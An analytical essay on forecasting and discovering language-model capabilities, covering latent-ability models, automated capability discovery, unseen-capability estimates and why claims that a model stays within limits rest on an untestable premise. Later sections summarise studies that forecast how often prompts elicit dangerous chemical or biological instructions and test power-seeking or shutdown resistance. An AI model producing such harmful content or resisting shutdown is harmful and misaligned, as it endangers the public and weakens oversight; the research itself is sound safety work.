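Models that do well on one task tend to do well on others. If a few underlying abilities explain most of this pattern, a forecaster who can estimate those abilities might predict a model's score on a task that nobody has run. That would undermine the fourth premise of the argument that forecasts cover only chosen targets, namely that neither loss nor results on listed tasks reveal a model's other capabilities.

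### Ability, loading and difficulty

The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. In its simplest form, the probability that model m succeeds at task t is

$$P(m,t) = \sigma(a_t\,\theta_m - b_t), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's loading, which measures how strongly success depends on the ability. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88% and −2 becomes 12%. If a task draws on several abilities, the forecaster multiplies each ability by its own loading, adds the products and subtracts the difficulty.

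Suppose a developer expects its next model to have an ability of 3 and wants to know whether it will be able to reconcile a company's accounts. Nobody has tested any model on this task. The ability score alone is not enough to predict the result, which also depends on the task's loading and difficulty. The model should succeed 88% of the time if the loading is 2 and the difficulty is 4, but 18% of the time if the loading is 0.5 and the difficulty is 3.

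The developer could find the missing numbers by testing older models. If a model with an ability of 1 succeeds 12% of the time and a model with an ability of 2 succeeds 50% of the time, then a − b = −2 and 2a − b = 0, so the loading a is 2 and the difficulty b is 4. These values give the forecast of 88%. But this is an ordinary capability forecast with ability in place of compute, and the task now has test results.

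Alternatively, the developer could describe the task and compare it with tasks that already have test results. If reconciling accounts resembles tasks with loadings of about 2 and difficulties between 3 and 5, the forecast is between 73% and 95%. This is less precise, but it doesn't require anyone to run the task.

### New models on old tasks

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced the best-known version of this approach for language models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight popular benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval, instead of training their own series of models. They used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that vary most from model to model. The first component was roughly an average of all the benchmarks and accounted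 for nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasised mathematics and code, the third mainly reflected programming, and all three together accounted for about 97%.

Within each family f, ability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

$$\theta_m \approx u_f \log C_m + v_f$$

The slope u and intercept v differ between model families because some training recipes convert compute into ability more efficiently than others. But the relation between ability and performance on a given task seemed to be the same for every family, so the researchers could fit it to all the models at once.

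Ruan and colleagues tested their method by fitting its curves to the 47 models with the least training compute and predicting the scores of the other 30. They included four BIG-bench tasks known for sudden improvements, such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. For the arithmetic tasks, they fitted the curves to even weaker models, because some of the 47 were already nearly perfect. Predictions based on the three components had a much lower squared error than those based on compute. They published their fitted curves in May 2024, and the predictions held up well when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. In a separate test, they used only much weaker models to accurately predict GPT-4's results on two collections of tasks that require a series of actions.

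This is strong evidence that a few abilities can predict a lot. But to estimate a task's loadings and difficulty, the researchers always needed weaker models' results on that task. Likewise, they could predict how much chain-of-thought prompting would help a stronger model only after testing weaker models with it, so their forecasting method would not have helped anyone in early 2020 who had not thought of the technique.

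Three factors may account for 97% of the variation in scores on eight widely used tests without capturing everything a model can do. Ruan and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of a different collection of tests in which three factors accounted for only 82% of the variation.

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a similar idea with a single ability. It is a broad index, meaning one score that summarises a model's results on many benchmarks, of which there are 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

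$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b]\big)$$

where C is now the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This is the earlier formula with a loading of α and a difficulty of αD. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on the first and from 25% to 72% on the second.

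The units are arbitrary. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to put the scores in a convenient range. Epoch AI found that the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If that trend continues from the 143 that OpenAI's o1 scored in December 2024, the best score would be about 169 in November 2026.

For a model with a score of 169, the formula predicts about 87% on WeirdML and over 99% on ARC-AGI. It cannot predict results on a benchmark that no model has taken, because Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the models that have taken it. According to the FAQ, a highly specialised model may also get a low overall score despite being very capable in its own field.

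Before a training run, a developer knows the compute budget but has no benchmark results for the new model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates the scores that a given amount of pretraining compute can yield after post-training. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to the scores of thousands of public models, so that 98% of models at each level of compute should score at or below it. At 10²⁴ operations, for example, the curves reach 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

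The researchers then fitted the curve to one period's models and checked it against the next period's. The share of newer models at or below the curve missed the intended 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The improvement is modest, and 2.2 points is not a small error when only 2% of models should be above the curve. The check also covered only amounts of compute that occurred in both periods, so it doesn't show how well the method would work for a model larger than any before it.

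### Old models on new tasks

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) described questions using 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences or understanding other people's beliefs. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", and every level has a written definition and three examples. A question about where a child will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other people's beliefs and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

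Some questions are hard for reasons that have little to do with ability. One scale therefore rates how unusual a question is, since a model may have memorised a common one. Another rates how much work a question involves, since ten easy sums marked as a single question are harder to get right than one but require no more mathematical skill. The researchers also rated how hard each answer was to guess.

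GPT-4o did the rating, which makes the method cheap enough to use on thousands of questions. On a sample that five people also rated, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the people's consensus.

The researchers then gave 15 language models 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. For each model, they trained a simple statistical predictor to estimate from the ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the question. One was a fine-tuned language model, and the other used standard numerical representations of words. The table gives the probability that each predictor ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.50:

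| Where the test questions came from | Ratings | Fine-tuned model | Word representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks also used in training | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The predicted probabilities were also fairly accurate. On new benchmarks they were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for the other two methods.

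This is some of the best evidence against the fourth premise, because the predictor had seen no results from the new benchmarks and still did much better than chance. It was less reliable for the strongest models. When it moved from predicting performance on new tasks to predicting performance on new benchmarks, its score fell from 0.85 to 0.83 for GPT-4o and from 0.81 to 0.71 for o1. Zhou and colleagues think the main problems were a shortage of very hard questions and too few combinations of demands in the training data. If so, a bigger and harder set of questions should help.

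Zhou and colleagues' method still has two requirements that a forecaster may not be able to meet. The questions must already be written, since GPT-4o rates each one individually, and the model must already exist, since each predictor learns from one model's answers. The method therefore predicts how existing models will perform on new tasks, while Ruan and colleagues predicted the performance of new models on tasks that already had results. Forecasting an unlisted capability of a future model means predicting for a new model and a new task at once, and the errors would presumably add up.

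Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, tested whether language models could predict benchmark scores without seeing the questions. They collected 2,290 benchmark results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from published papers. For each result, a language model described the task, the data, the scoring rule and the prompting method, leaving out the benchmark's name and any results. Other language models then predicted the score on a scale from 0 to 100, using only the description.

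GPT-5 was the best predictor, with an average error of 14.7 points on results from 2023 and 2024 and 14.8 on results from 2025. Always guessing the overall average would have given errors of 21.4 and 23.0, so using the descriptions reduced the error by about a third. Seven doctoral students who made 20 predictions each did only slightly better than guessing the average, with an error of 19.6 against 21.7.

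GPT-5 might have memorized some of the published results, so the researchers also had it predict 79 results from papers that had just come out. Its error was 15.0 points, or 14.1 with web search, compared with 25.5 for the average. Memorization therefore seems unlikely to explain most of its success.

An error of 15 points is still large, since a forecast of 50% could mean that the model usually fails or that it usually succeeds. Park and colleagues recommend the method only for deciding which benchmarks are worth building. They found that GPT-5 was better at comparing the difficulty of two versions of a test than at predicting the exact scores.

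The test may also somewhat overstate how well the method works. By the time GPT-5 made its predictions, there was already plenty of text about the strengths and weaknesses of GPT-4 and GPT-4o for it to learn from. No such text exists for a model that a company has not yet trained. The task descriptions also came from finished papers, and an early idea for a task would usually be vaguer.

Patel and colleagues take a middle way between testing a model on a task and describing the task in words. Their proxy metrics measure how well a model predicts the text of expert solutions. They chose the best combination of metrics on four reasoning benchmarks and used it to rank 18 models on two others. The average rank correlation with the models' true performance was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for general loss. So information about a specific task can reveal a lot that general loss does not, although this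 result only ranks existing models.

### When the training method changes

All these methods assume that future models will resemble past ones in some way. That assumption became harder to rely on in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Such models write out long chains of thought before they respond, and developers train them with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that is rewarded, such as reaching a correct answer.

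A new training method can change how much ability a given amount of compute produces. The values of u and v in the equation for model families then change, and a forecaster can't know the new values until somebody has trained models with the method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch index, was written partly to detect such accelerations. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* later found that the best score on the index began rising almost twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning arrived. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. A forecaster who extended that slower trend for two years from September 2024 would have been about 16 points too low. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, an error that large would mean forecasting 3% when the true score was 50%.

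*Prescriptive Scaling* found a similar change in mathematics. On four of the six benchmarks, the curve relating compute to attainable scores barely moved over time, but on hard mathematics problems it kept rising. The researchers estimated that the best models with 13 billion parameters could score about 3% on these problems at the start of their data and 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the estimate rose from 15% to 52%. They acknowledge that a new kind of recipe could push the curve up again. A forecaster would notice this only after new models had been built and too many of them had scored above the curve.

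This kind of error is easy to correct once a new model is available, because testers can run it on a few benchmarks and measure its ability directly. It is harder to deal with a training method that introduces a new ability. Suppose that success on some task really depends on two abilities:

$$P = \sigma(2\theta + 3\varphi - 4)$$

If φ is zero for every existing model, their results will fit σ(2θ − 4) perfectly, and further testing of those models will not reveal the missing term. Suppose a developer then trains a model with θ = 1.5 and φ = 1. Even with an accurate measurement of θ, the forecast is 27%, but the model succeeds 88% of the time.

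*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) describes a prediction method that failed on a new kind of model. The study concerns tests that have become too easy to distinguish between strong models, as Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had for Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers tested whether the way a model solves easy problems could be used to predict how it would do on harder ones. They called a question easy if the three best models from the previous half-year had all answered it correctly. They then tried to predict new models' ability on the remaining questions, as measured by item response theory, from their correct solutions to the easy ones.

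The best method was to have a language model compare two solutions at a time and judge which showed more ability. Across 16 models and four subjects, its mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models. The other methods had errors of 0.86 to 1.01. The baseline was not hard to beat, since it assumed no progress. Even so, in separate analyses of each subject, the comparisons improved on it significantly only in coding and cybersecurity.

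The method failed badly on mathematics in early 2025. Its error was 0.24 for the three new non-reasoning models and 6.20 for the five new reasoning models. It underestimated each reasoning model's ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. With a loading of 1, an underestimate of 2.5 units would turn a true success rate of 75% into a forecast of 20%.

High ability alone does not seem to explain the failure. In the main tests, which used models from late 2025 and early 2026, the comparisons were about as accurate for models far beyond the previous generation as for those closer to it. Nor did the judges fail only because long chains of thought confused them. When the researchers removed the reasoning text, the error fell to 3.37 but was still very high. The relation between how a model solved easy problems and how well it could do on hard ones had changed in some way. This doesn't prove that reasoning models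 had a wholly new ability, but a forecaster who relied on the old relation would have been wrong whether or not they did.

### How far the fourth premise falls

Results on tested tasks clearly carry information about untested ones, so forecasts need not be limited to tasks with test results. For a new task, a forecaster needs a description instead, and writing a paragraph about a task takes much less work than building a benchmark for it. A developer could screen thousands of possible tasks this way and test only those on which the next model seems likely to do well.

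Predicting performance without test results might help forecasters cover the enormous number of ways to combine tasks. For example, a language model could describe and rate all 20,706 pairs of BIG-bench tasks. But when Park and colleagues examined the 100 largest errors in predicted accuracy, they found that in 32 of them the predictor had underestimated how mistakes build up over several steps. Forecasts for combined tasks might therefore be systematically too high.

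A person or program must still come up with the description. If a forecaster in 2021 had asked how well a language model could recommend films, these methods might have given a reasonable answer, since the task mostly requires knowledge of films and some ability to infer people's tastes. But hardly anyone asked. A description can also leave out the prompt that matters most, as OpenAI's arithmetic tests of GPT-3 did.

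The list of abilities is incomplete. Zhou and colleagues designed their 18 scales for language models and left out images and robotics, so the scales cannot rate how hard it is for a video generator to draw a path through a maze. They suggest adding more scales, which would help with abilities that people already recognise. An ability that first appears in the next model would still be missing, and so would every capability that depends on it.

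The errors that reasoning models caused were also mostly in the same direction. Forecasts that extended the slower trend in the index, the earlier curves for mathematics or the comparisons of solutions would each have underestimated the new models, and so would an average of the three.

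## Searching a trained model for unlisted capabilities

Once a model exists, people can look for its unlisted capabilities instead of predicting them. A developer can release the model and watch what users do with it, ask experts to explore it, or have a second AI model search it automatically. These are all forms of open-ended testing, which has no fixed task list. Such testing finds a capability only if a person or model tries a prompt that reveals it.

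### Discovery by users

Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, said at a conference on generative AI in February 2023 that "you have to deploy it to a million people" before discovering some of the things a model can do. The *Washington Post* reported the remark, and Matuschak (2023) reproduces the passage in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*. Amodei explained that OpenAI found unanticipated capabilities while training GPT-3, such as speaking Italian and writing Python. After the release, the company learned from a user's tweet that the model could also make websites in JavaScript.

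These examples only partly support the remark. OpenAI staff found the Italian and the Python before the public had used the model. Only the websites came from a user, and a tester who knew about the Python could easily have tried JavaScript. Chain-of-thought prompting, which players of a fantasy game seem to have discovered, would have been a better example.

Amodei has since made the same point, more cautiously in 2023 than in 2025. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that it was "not currently easy" to understand all of a system's bad behaviours without releasing it widely, and used this to argue for funding research on testing. In 2025, according to the transcript of CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people have it, and that tests by a company's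 researchers or by governments cannot establish it for certain.

An unlisted ability is more likely to be found when a model has many users. Suppose one user in 100,000 would happen to enter a prompt that reveals the ability. The probability that at least one person does so is about 0.1% with a hundred independent testers and over 99.99% with a million users.

The user must also notice the ability and tell someone. A person who finds that a model is good at fraud has a reason to keep quiet, so public reports probably underrepresent harmful abilities. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic monitors how people use its models, partly in the hope of seeing early signs of what somebody might do with the next one. Monitoring relies less on users reporting what they find, but Anthropic still has to recognise an unfamiliar use.

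### Exploration by experts

An expert can recognise abilities that most users would miss. Amodei's testimony describes a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity specialists of whether language models could help someone misuse biology. They focused on steps that require specialised knowledge and can't be looked up on Google or in a textbook. The models could fill in some of these steps, though incompletely and unreliably. An ordinary user would have had trouble telling a correct answer from a merely plausible one, or knowing which answers were already easy to find.

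But the specialists started with a danger they had already named. The researchers who tried 62 visual tasks on Veo 3 ran a more open-ended search and found abilities that few people would have expected of a video generator. Their search was still limited to the tasks they could think of.

The capabilities testers find also depend on which version of the model they have. People who have used pretrained models, without the fine-tuning that turns them into assistants, report that these models can sometimes identify a draft's author from the prose alone. An assistant trained to avoid speculation may decline to guess, so testers who see only the assistant could conclude that the model lacks this ability.

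### Automated Capability Discovery

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) used a language model in place of a human explorer. In their method, Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), a "scientist" model invents tasks and a "subject" model attempts them. The same model can play both roles.

ACD organises its search into task families. Each is a short program that tests one capability, with a description, several specific problems, instructions for the subject and a scoring rule. A trivial one might ask the subject to repeat "Hello, world!" and check that the output matches exactly. The search then runs in a loop:

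1. The program keeps an archive of the task families discovered so far. The researchers start it off with a few trivial ones.
2. The scientist receives a random sample from the archive and proposes a new task family, written in Python. It checks its own code for errors and adjusts the difficulty according to how easily the subject solves the problems.
3. A novelty filter finds the most similar families in the archive by comparing numerical representations of their text. The scientist then judges whether the proposal is "interestingly new" and discards it if not.
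4. The subject attempts the problems, using chain-of-thought reasoning.
5. Code scores the answers where only one answer is correct, and GPT-4o judges the rest. The archive records tasks that the subject solves consistently as discovered capabilities, and tasks that it fails consistently as failure modes.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each. The tasks fell into 25 clusters, including puzzles, programming, creative writing and the interpretation of legal texts. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues that the researchers could not find online, but it failed to carry out a sequence of three arithmetic operations. Asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it did not replace "dog".

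Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores mostly matched human judgments of whether GPT-4o had succeeded, with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 is 1 when the scorer passes exactly the answers that people pass, and it falls when the scorer passes wrong answers or rejects right ones. The scorer passed slightly too many answers, and its scores matched human judgments less often on tasks that people rated very difficult. The lower agreement on these tasks is a real weakness because a surprising new capability is quite likely to involve a very difficult task.

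After 5,000 generations, about 20% of the tasks the scientist proposed were still passing the novelty filter, compared with an average of 27% over the whole run. Lu, Hu and Clune take the continued supply of new tasks as a sign that the search had not fully uncovered what GPT-4o could do.

That is probably true, but many of the new tasks may require the same few skills, so the 1,330 tasks could count as only a handful of capabilities under the latent-factor definition.

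The results also depended heavily on which model acted as the scientist. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 searched GPT-4o instead, it found 2,873 new tasks in 46 clusters. It covered most of the ground that GPT-4o had covered and added more unusual tasks, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. Repeated runs with GPT-4o as the scientist produced much the same collection each time. The researchers see this consistency as a strength because it gives each model a stable profile, but it also suggests that running the same scientist for longer may mostly fill in areas it already favours. The researchers recommend using several scientists and treating the method as a supplement to existing safety tests.

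ACD can find behavior that the scientist model could not have learned about from its training data. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, before the release of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model that GPT-4o also searched. In that search, GPT-4o found 1,395 new tasks, including a logic puzzle that sent Llama 3 8B into an endless loop.

The experiments do not show how well ACD finds important capabilities. Most of the published examples are puzzles and odd failures, and all the tasks involved a single exchange of text. A harder test would be to fine-tune a model to have an obscure skill and see whether a scientist model given no information about the skill could find it.

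### Successors to ACD

Later systems have made the search more systematic or put it to other uses. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) has a language model divide a named domain into capabilities and write tasks for each. The method then repeatedly picks the capability whose test results should be most informative, and estimates performance on those it doesn't test. In mathematics, this produced 78 capabilities and over 8,500 tasks. The method should miss fewer capabilities within a domain than ACD's open-ended search, but someone has to name the domain first.

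Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, extended ACD's method of generating tasks. Their system, AC/DC, changes the models as well as the tasks. It merges the weights of existing models, adds small random changes, and keeps models that solve different problems from one another. A larger model writes harder, easier or different versions of the tasks. The resulting groups of eight small models answered about 3% more benchmark questions than GPT-4o on average, with a question counted as answered if any of the eight got it right. Much of this came from having eight attempts, since the groups beat a single small model prompted eight times by only about 2%.

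AC/DC is mainly a way to develop models, and it is less suitable for monitoring them because it removes tasks that no current model can solve. This saves computing power, but a tester would want to keep those tasks for the next model. Dai and colleagues also evolved only small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, so their results don't show how well the method would explore a frontier model. A stronger model might be harder to explore, but it could also be a much better scientist.

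### Estimating what remains undiscovered

If the search keeps finding new things, a developer will want to know how many are left. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species in a forest. The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, that uses only the species that have turned up so far. If a naturalist has made N observations, and n₁ species appear exactly once among them, then

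$$P(\text{next observation is a new species}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}.$$

The reasoning is fairly simple. If a species accounts for a share p of all observations, the probability of seeing it exactly once in N independent observations is

$$N\,p\,(1-p)^{N-1}.$$

The probability that only the last observation is of this species is the same expression without the factor of N. Summing over all species gives the chance that the last observation was a new discovery, which equals the expected number of species seen exactly once, divided by N. The next observation should be only slightly less likely to be new.

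Suppose a developer collects 1,000 independent reports of things users have got a model to do. The reports describe 300 different abilities, of which 120 appear once, 50 twice and 25 three times. The chance that the next report describes a new ability is about 120/1,000, or 12%.

This doesn't tell the developer how many abilities are missing. There might be 120 that each account for one report in a thousand, or 12,000 that each account for one in 100,000. To estimate how many new abilities would appear in t times as many further reports, statisticians extend the formula:

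$$U(t) = n_1t - n_2t^2 + n_3t^3 - \dots$$

where n₂ is the number of abilities that appear twice, and so on. For another 100 reports, t is 0.1, and the first three terms give 12 − 0.5 + 0.025, or about 11.5 new abilities. For another 10,000 reports, t is 10, and the same terms are 1,200, −5,000 and 25,000. The estimate has become useless, because small accidents in the counts now change it enormously. A smoothed version of the formula shrinks the later terms to keep it under control.

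Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied the smoothed version to language models. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems, checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and merged different names for the same theorem. From the number of theorems that came up once, twice and so on, they estimated how many would appear if they asked a hundred times as often again. Five of the results were:

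| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 1,432 | 1,706 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 1,035 | 1,331 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 |

GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had the higher estimated total. Li and colleagues consider the ranking by estimated total more plausible because GPT-4o learned from more data. They checked the method by hiding part of the responses and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part would contain. The predictions were very close when the hidden part was up to three times the size of the visible part.

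That is good evidence for modest extrapolation, but the totals in the table extrapolate by a factor of 100. Some of the totals are also hard to believe. A model with 3 billion parameters is very unlikely to be able to state over six times as many theorems as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More likely, Claude kept repeating the same famous ones, so the estimate reflects how varied a model's answers are as well as how many theorems it can state.

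A similar experiment on human diseases produced contradictory estimates for one model, Mistral 7B. The estimated total was 1,276 for all diseases but 1,723 for diseases of specific parts of the body, which are a subset of all diseases.

The estimates depend on how the researchers sampled the answers. Clearer instructions, requests for more names at once and a higher temperature (which makes a model's output more random) all raised the number of theorems seen and the estimated total. So the method estimates how many theorems the model would eventually state when asked in a particular way. A theorem that the model would state only in response to a different prompt has zero probability under this one, so it adds nothing to the count of theorems seen once or to the estimate.

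The same problem would be worse for capabilities, because the model doing the searching may have the same blind spots as the model it tests. GPT-4o is unlikely to propose a task that requires an idea missing from its training data, and a related model probably has many of the same gaps. An estimate of how many tasks remained, based on GPT-4o's proposals, would at best have included only the tasks that GPT-4o would eventually propose. Claude Sonnet 3.5 proposed additional tasks, which shows that such an estimate could be far too low.

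ACD's proposals also violate the assumption that observations are independent, because the scientist model sees part of the archive and is instructed to propose something different. The 20% of proposals that were still new at the end therefore partly measures how well the model follows that instruction.

Capabilities are also harder to count than theorems. A database can usually settle whether two names refer to the same theorem. Li and colleagues limit their method to knowledge of this kind and note that knowing a theorem's name is not the same as understanding it. They regard even proof techniques as hard to count automatically. Capabilities have no agreed counting rule, and merging or splitting reports of them would change n₁ and therefore the estimate. For now, a developer could reasonably use the Good-Turing estimate to decide whether a particular search is worth continuing, but not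 to state how many of a model's capabilities remain undiscovered.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

Statistical methods are more useful when people already know what behaviour they are looking for. Language models handle billions of requests a day, so a behaviour that occurs once in a million requests would occur thousands of times a day. A test of a few thousand prompts would probably miss it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that behaviour nobody observed during development is likely to become prominent after release.

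In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict rare behaviours from a small test. They measured each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's response shows a specified behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A prompt that doesn't elicit the behaviour in a single test may still have a small probability of eliciting it, which a pass-or-fail result doesn't capture.

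Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records and rare disasters, the researchers assumed that for large n

$$-\log Q(n) = k\,n^{-c}$$

where k and c are positive constants. They fitted the constants to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test and extended the curve.

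Suppose the top prompt in a hundred works once in 10,000 attempts and the top prompt in a thousand works once in 1,000. If Q is the top prompt's success rate, −log Q (in base 10) has fallen from 4 to 3, so the tenfold increase in prompts multiplied it by 0.75. If the same ratio holds for the next two tenfold increases, −log Q will fall to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. The top prompt in 10,000 would then work about 0.6% of the time, and the top prompt in 100,000 about 2% of the time.

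The main experiments tested several of Anthropic's models on 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each substance. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Over a wider range of test sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on extremes. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

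Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but differs from the probability of any useful answer. A smaller test sampled full responses and looked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down.

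Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. They also assumed that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, but real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also forecast the worst prompts reliably, though it extrapolated much less, using 30% of a set of 7,725 paraphrased requests to predict the risk in the other 70%.

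The forecaster has to specify the behaviour first because every number in the calculation depends on it. Without a rule for deciding whether each response shows the behaviour, prompts have no elicitation probabilities, and there is nothing to extrapolate from. The test prompts also depend on the behaviour, since the researchers generated them by asking for ways to obtain each substance. The forecast would have been the same if some of the responses had shown an unrelated capability, such as skill at chess.

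Later work has refined the measurements without removing this requirement. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers more precise estimates for single rare events, which could be used in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains AI agents so that their worst results are easier to forecast from a small sample, but it needs a risk score to define "worst". *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that many methods for rare events restrict the target to specific features of the output. Developers can use these methods to estimate how often a known danger will occur, but they need some other kind of search to identify the danger.

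### What searching cannot do

Testers can search a model only once it has been at least partly trained, so the search cannot inform the decision to pay for its training run. Amodei recommended in his testimony that models be tested at regular checkpoints during training, which would give some warning before a run ends. Each test can detect only what the model has learned so far, so testers would have to repeat the search as it learned more. Users discover capabilities later still, when many people may already have access to any harmful ones.

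A search can show that a model has a capability, but it can't show that the model lacks one. One reliable demonstration proves that a model can solve a maze. If testers try 3,000 randomly chosen prompts and see no sign of a particular behaviour, they can be 95% confident that it occurs on fewer than about one prompt in a thousand. That still allows up to about a million cases in a billion requests. The calculation also covers only that behaviour and prompts from the same source, so the behaviour could still appear if someone finds a better prompt, fine-tunes the model or connects it to a new tool. The same limitation applies when ACD classifies a task as a failure mode.

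## What this means for claims that a system will stay within limits

Before releasing a model, a developer may have to argue that it can't do certain things. This is called a bound claim. It can be a claim that an AI system cannot do more than a stated set of things ("this assistant can only answer questions about our products") or that it cannot do a stated harmful thing ("this model cannot help anyone shut down a power grid"). Developers usually support such claims with test results and forecasts, which are much better evidence about how a model does on the tests than about everything else it might do.

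### The missing premise

Let L be the list of tasks that a forecaster chose. A set of capability forecasts for a model m has the form

$$\text{for every } t \in L:\quad S(m,t) \approx \hat{s}_t$$

where S is the model's actual score on task t and ŝ is the predicted one. Some of the predicted scores may be low. A forecast that the next model will score under 5% on a task does set a limit, but only for that task.

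The claim about the product assistant has a different form:

$$\text{for every } t:\quad \text{Can}(m,t) \Rightarrow t \in L.$$

If H is the set of all harmful tasks, the claim that a model can do nothing harmful is

$$\text{for every } t \in H:\quad \text{not Can}(m,t).$$

Both formulas cover tasks that nobody has written down. Suppose that all the forecasts are correct, and that the model fails at every harmful task on the list. The developer then knows that the model can't do the harmful tasks somebody thought of. Getting from there to the bound claim takes one more premise:

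$$H \subseteq L.$$

The argument assumes that the list of tested tasks includes every harmful task. Test scores can't establish this, because it is a statement about the list rather than the model. A developer could rely on a weaker premise, that the model can't do any of the harmful tasks missing from the list, but that restates the claim that the model will stay within limits, applied to the tasks nobody tested.

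A claim that a general-purpose model can do only the things on a list is almost certainly false, as the players of AI Dungeon showed. But some claims about limits are true because of how the system is built. If a program discards everything a model writes except the words "approve" and "refuse", the system as a whole can't write a poem, whatever the model has learned. Setting this kind of limit doesn't require knowing the model's capabilities, but it removes most of what makes a general model useful.

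### The unexpected capabilities problem

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an "unexpected capabilities problem" for governments, in which dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, both during development and after release. Its 24 authors, from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, argue that specific capabilities can appear suddenly even when loss improves smoothly, and that it is nearly impossible to test a model on every task.

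Fine-tuning, better prompts and new tools keep extending what people can do with a model after its release. A claim that a model will stay within certain limits may therefore hold with this year's tools but fail with next year's. Users also find weaknesses long after release. Years after GPT-3 came out, one user discovered that a single odd string of characters made it malfunction.

Safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, especially against a dangerous capability that the developer doesn't know about and so didn't design them to block. Model weights can also leak. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA models, and within about a week users had posted the weights on several public websites. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability after such a leak cannot withdraw the model.

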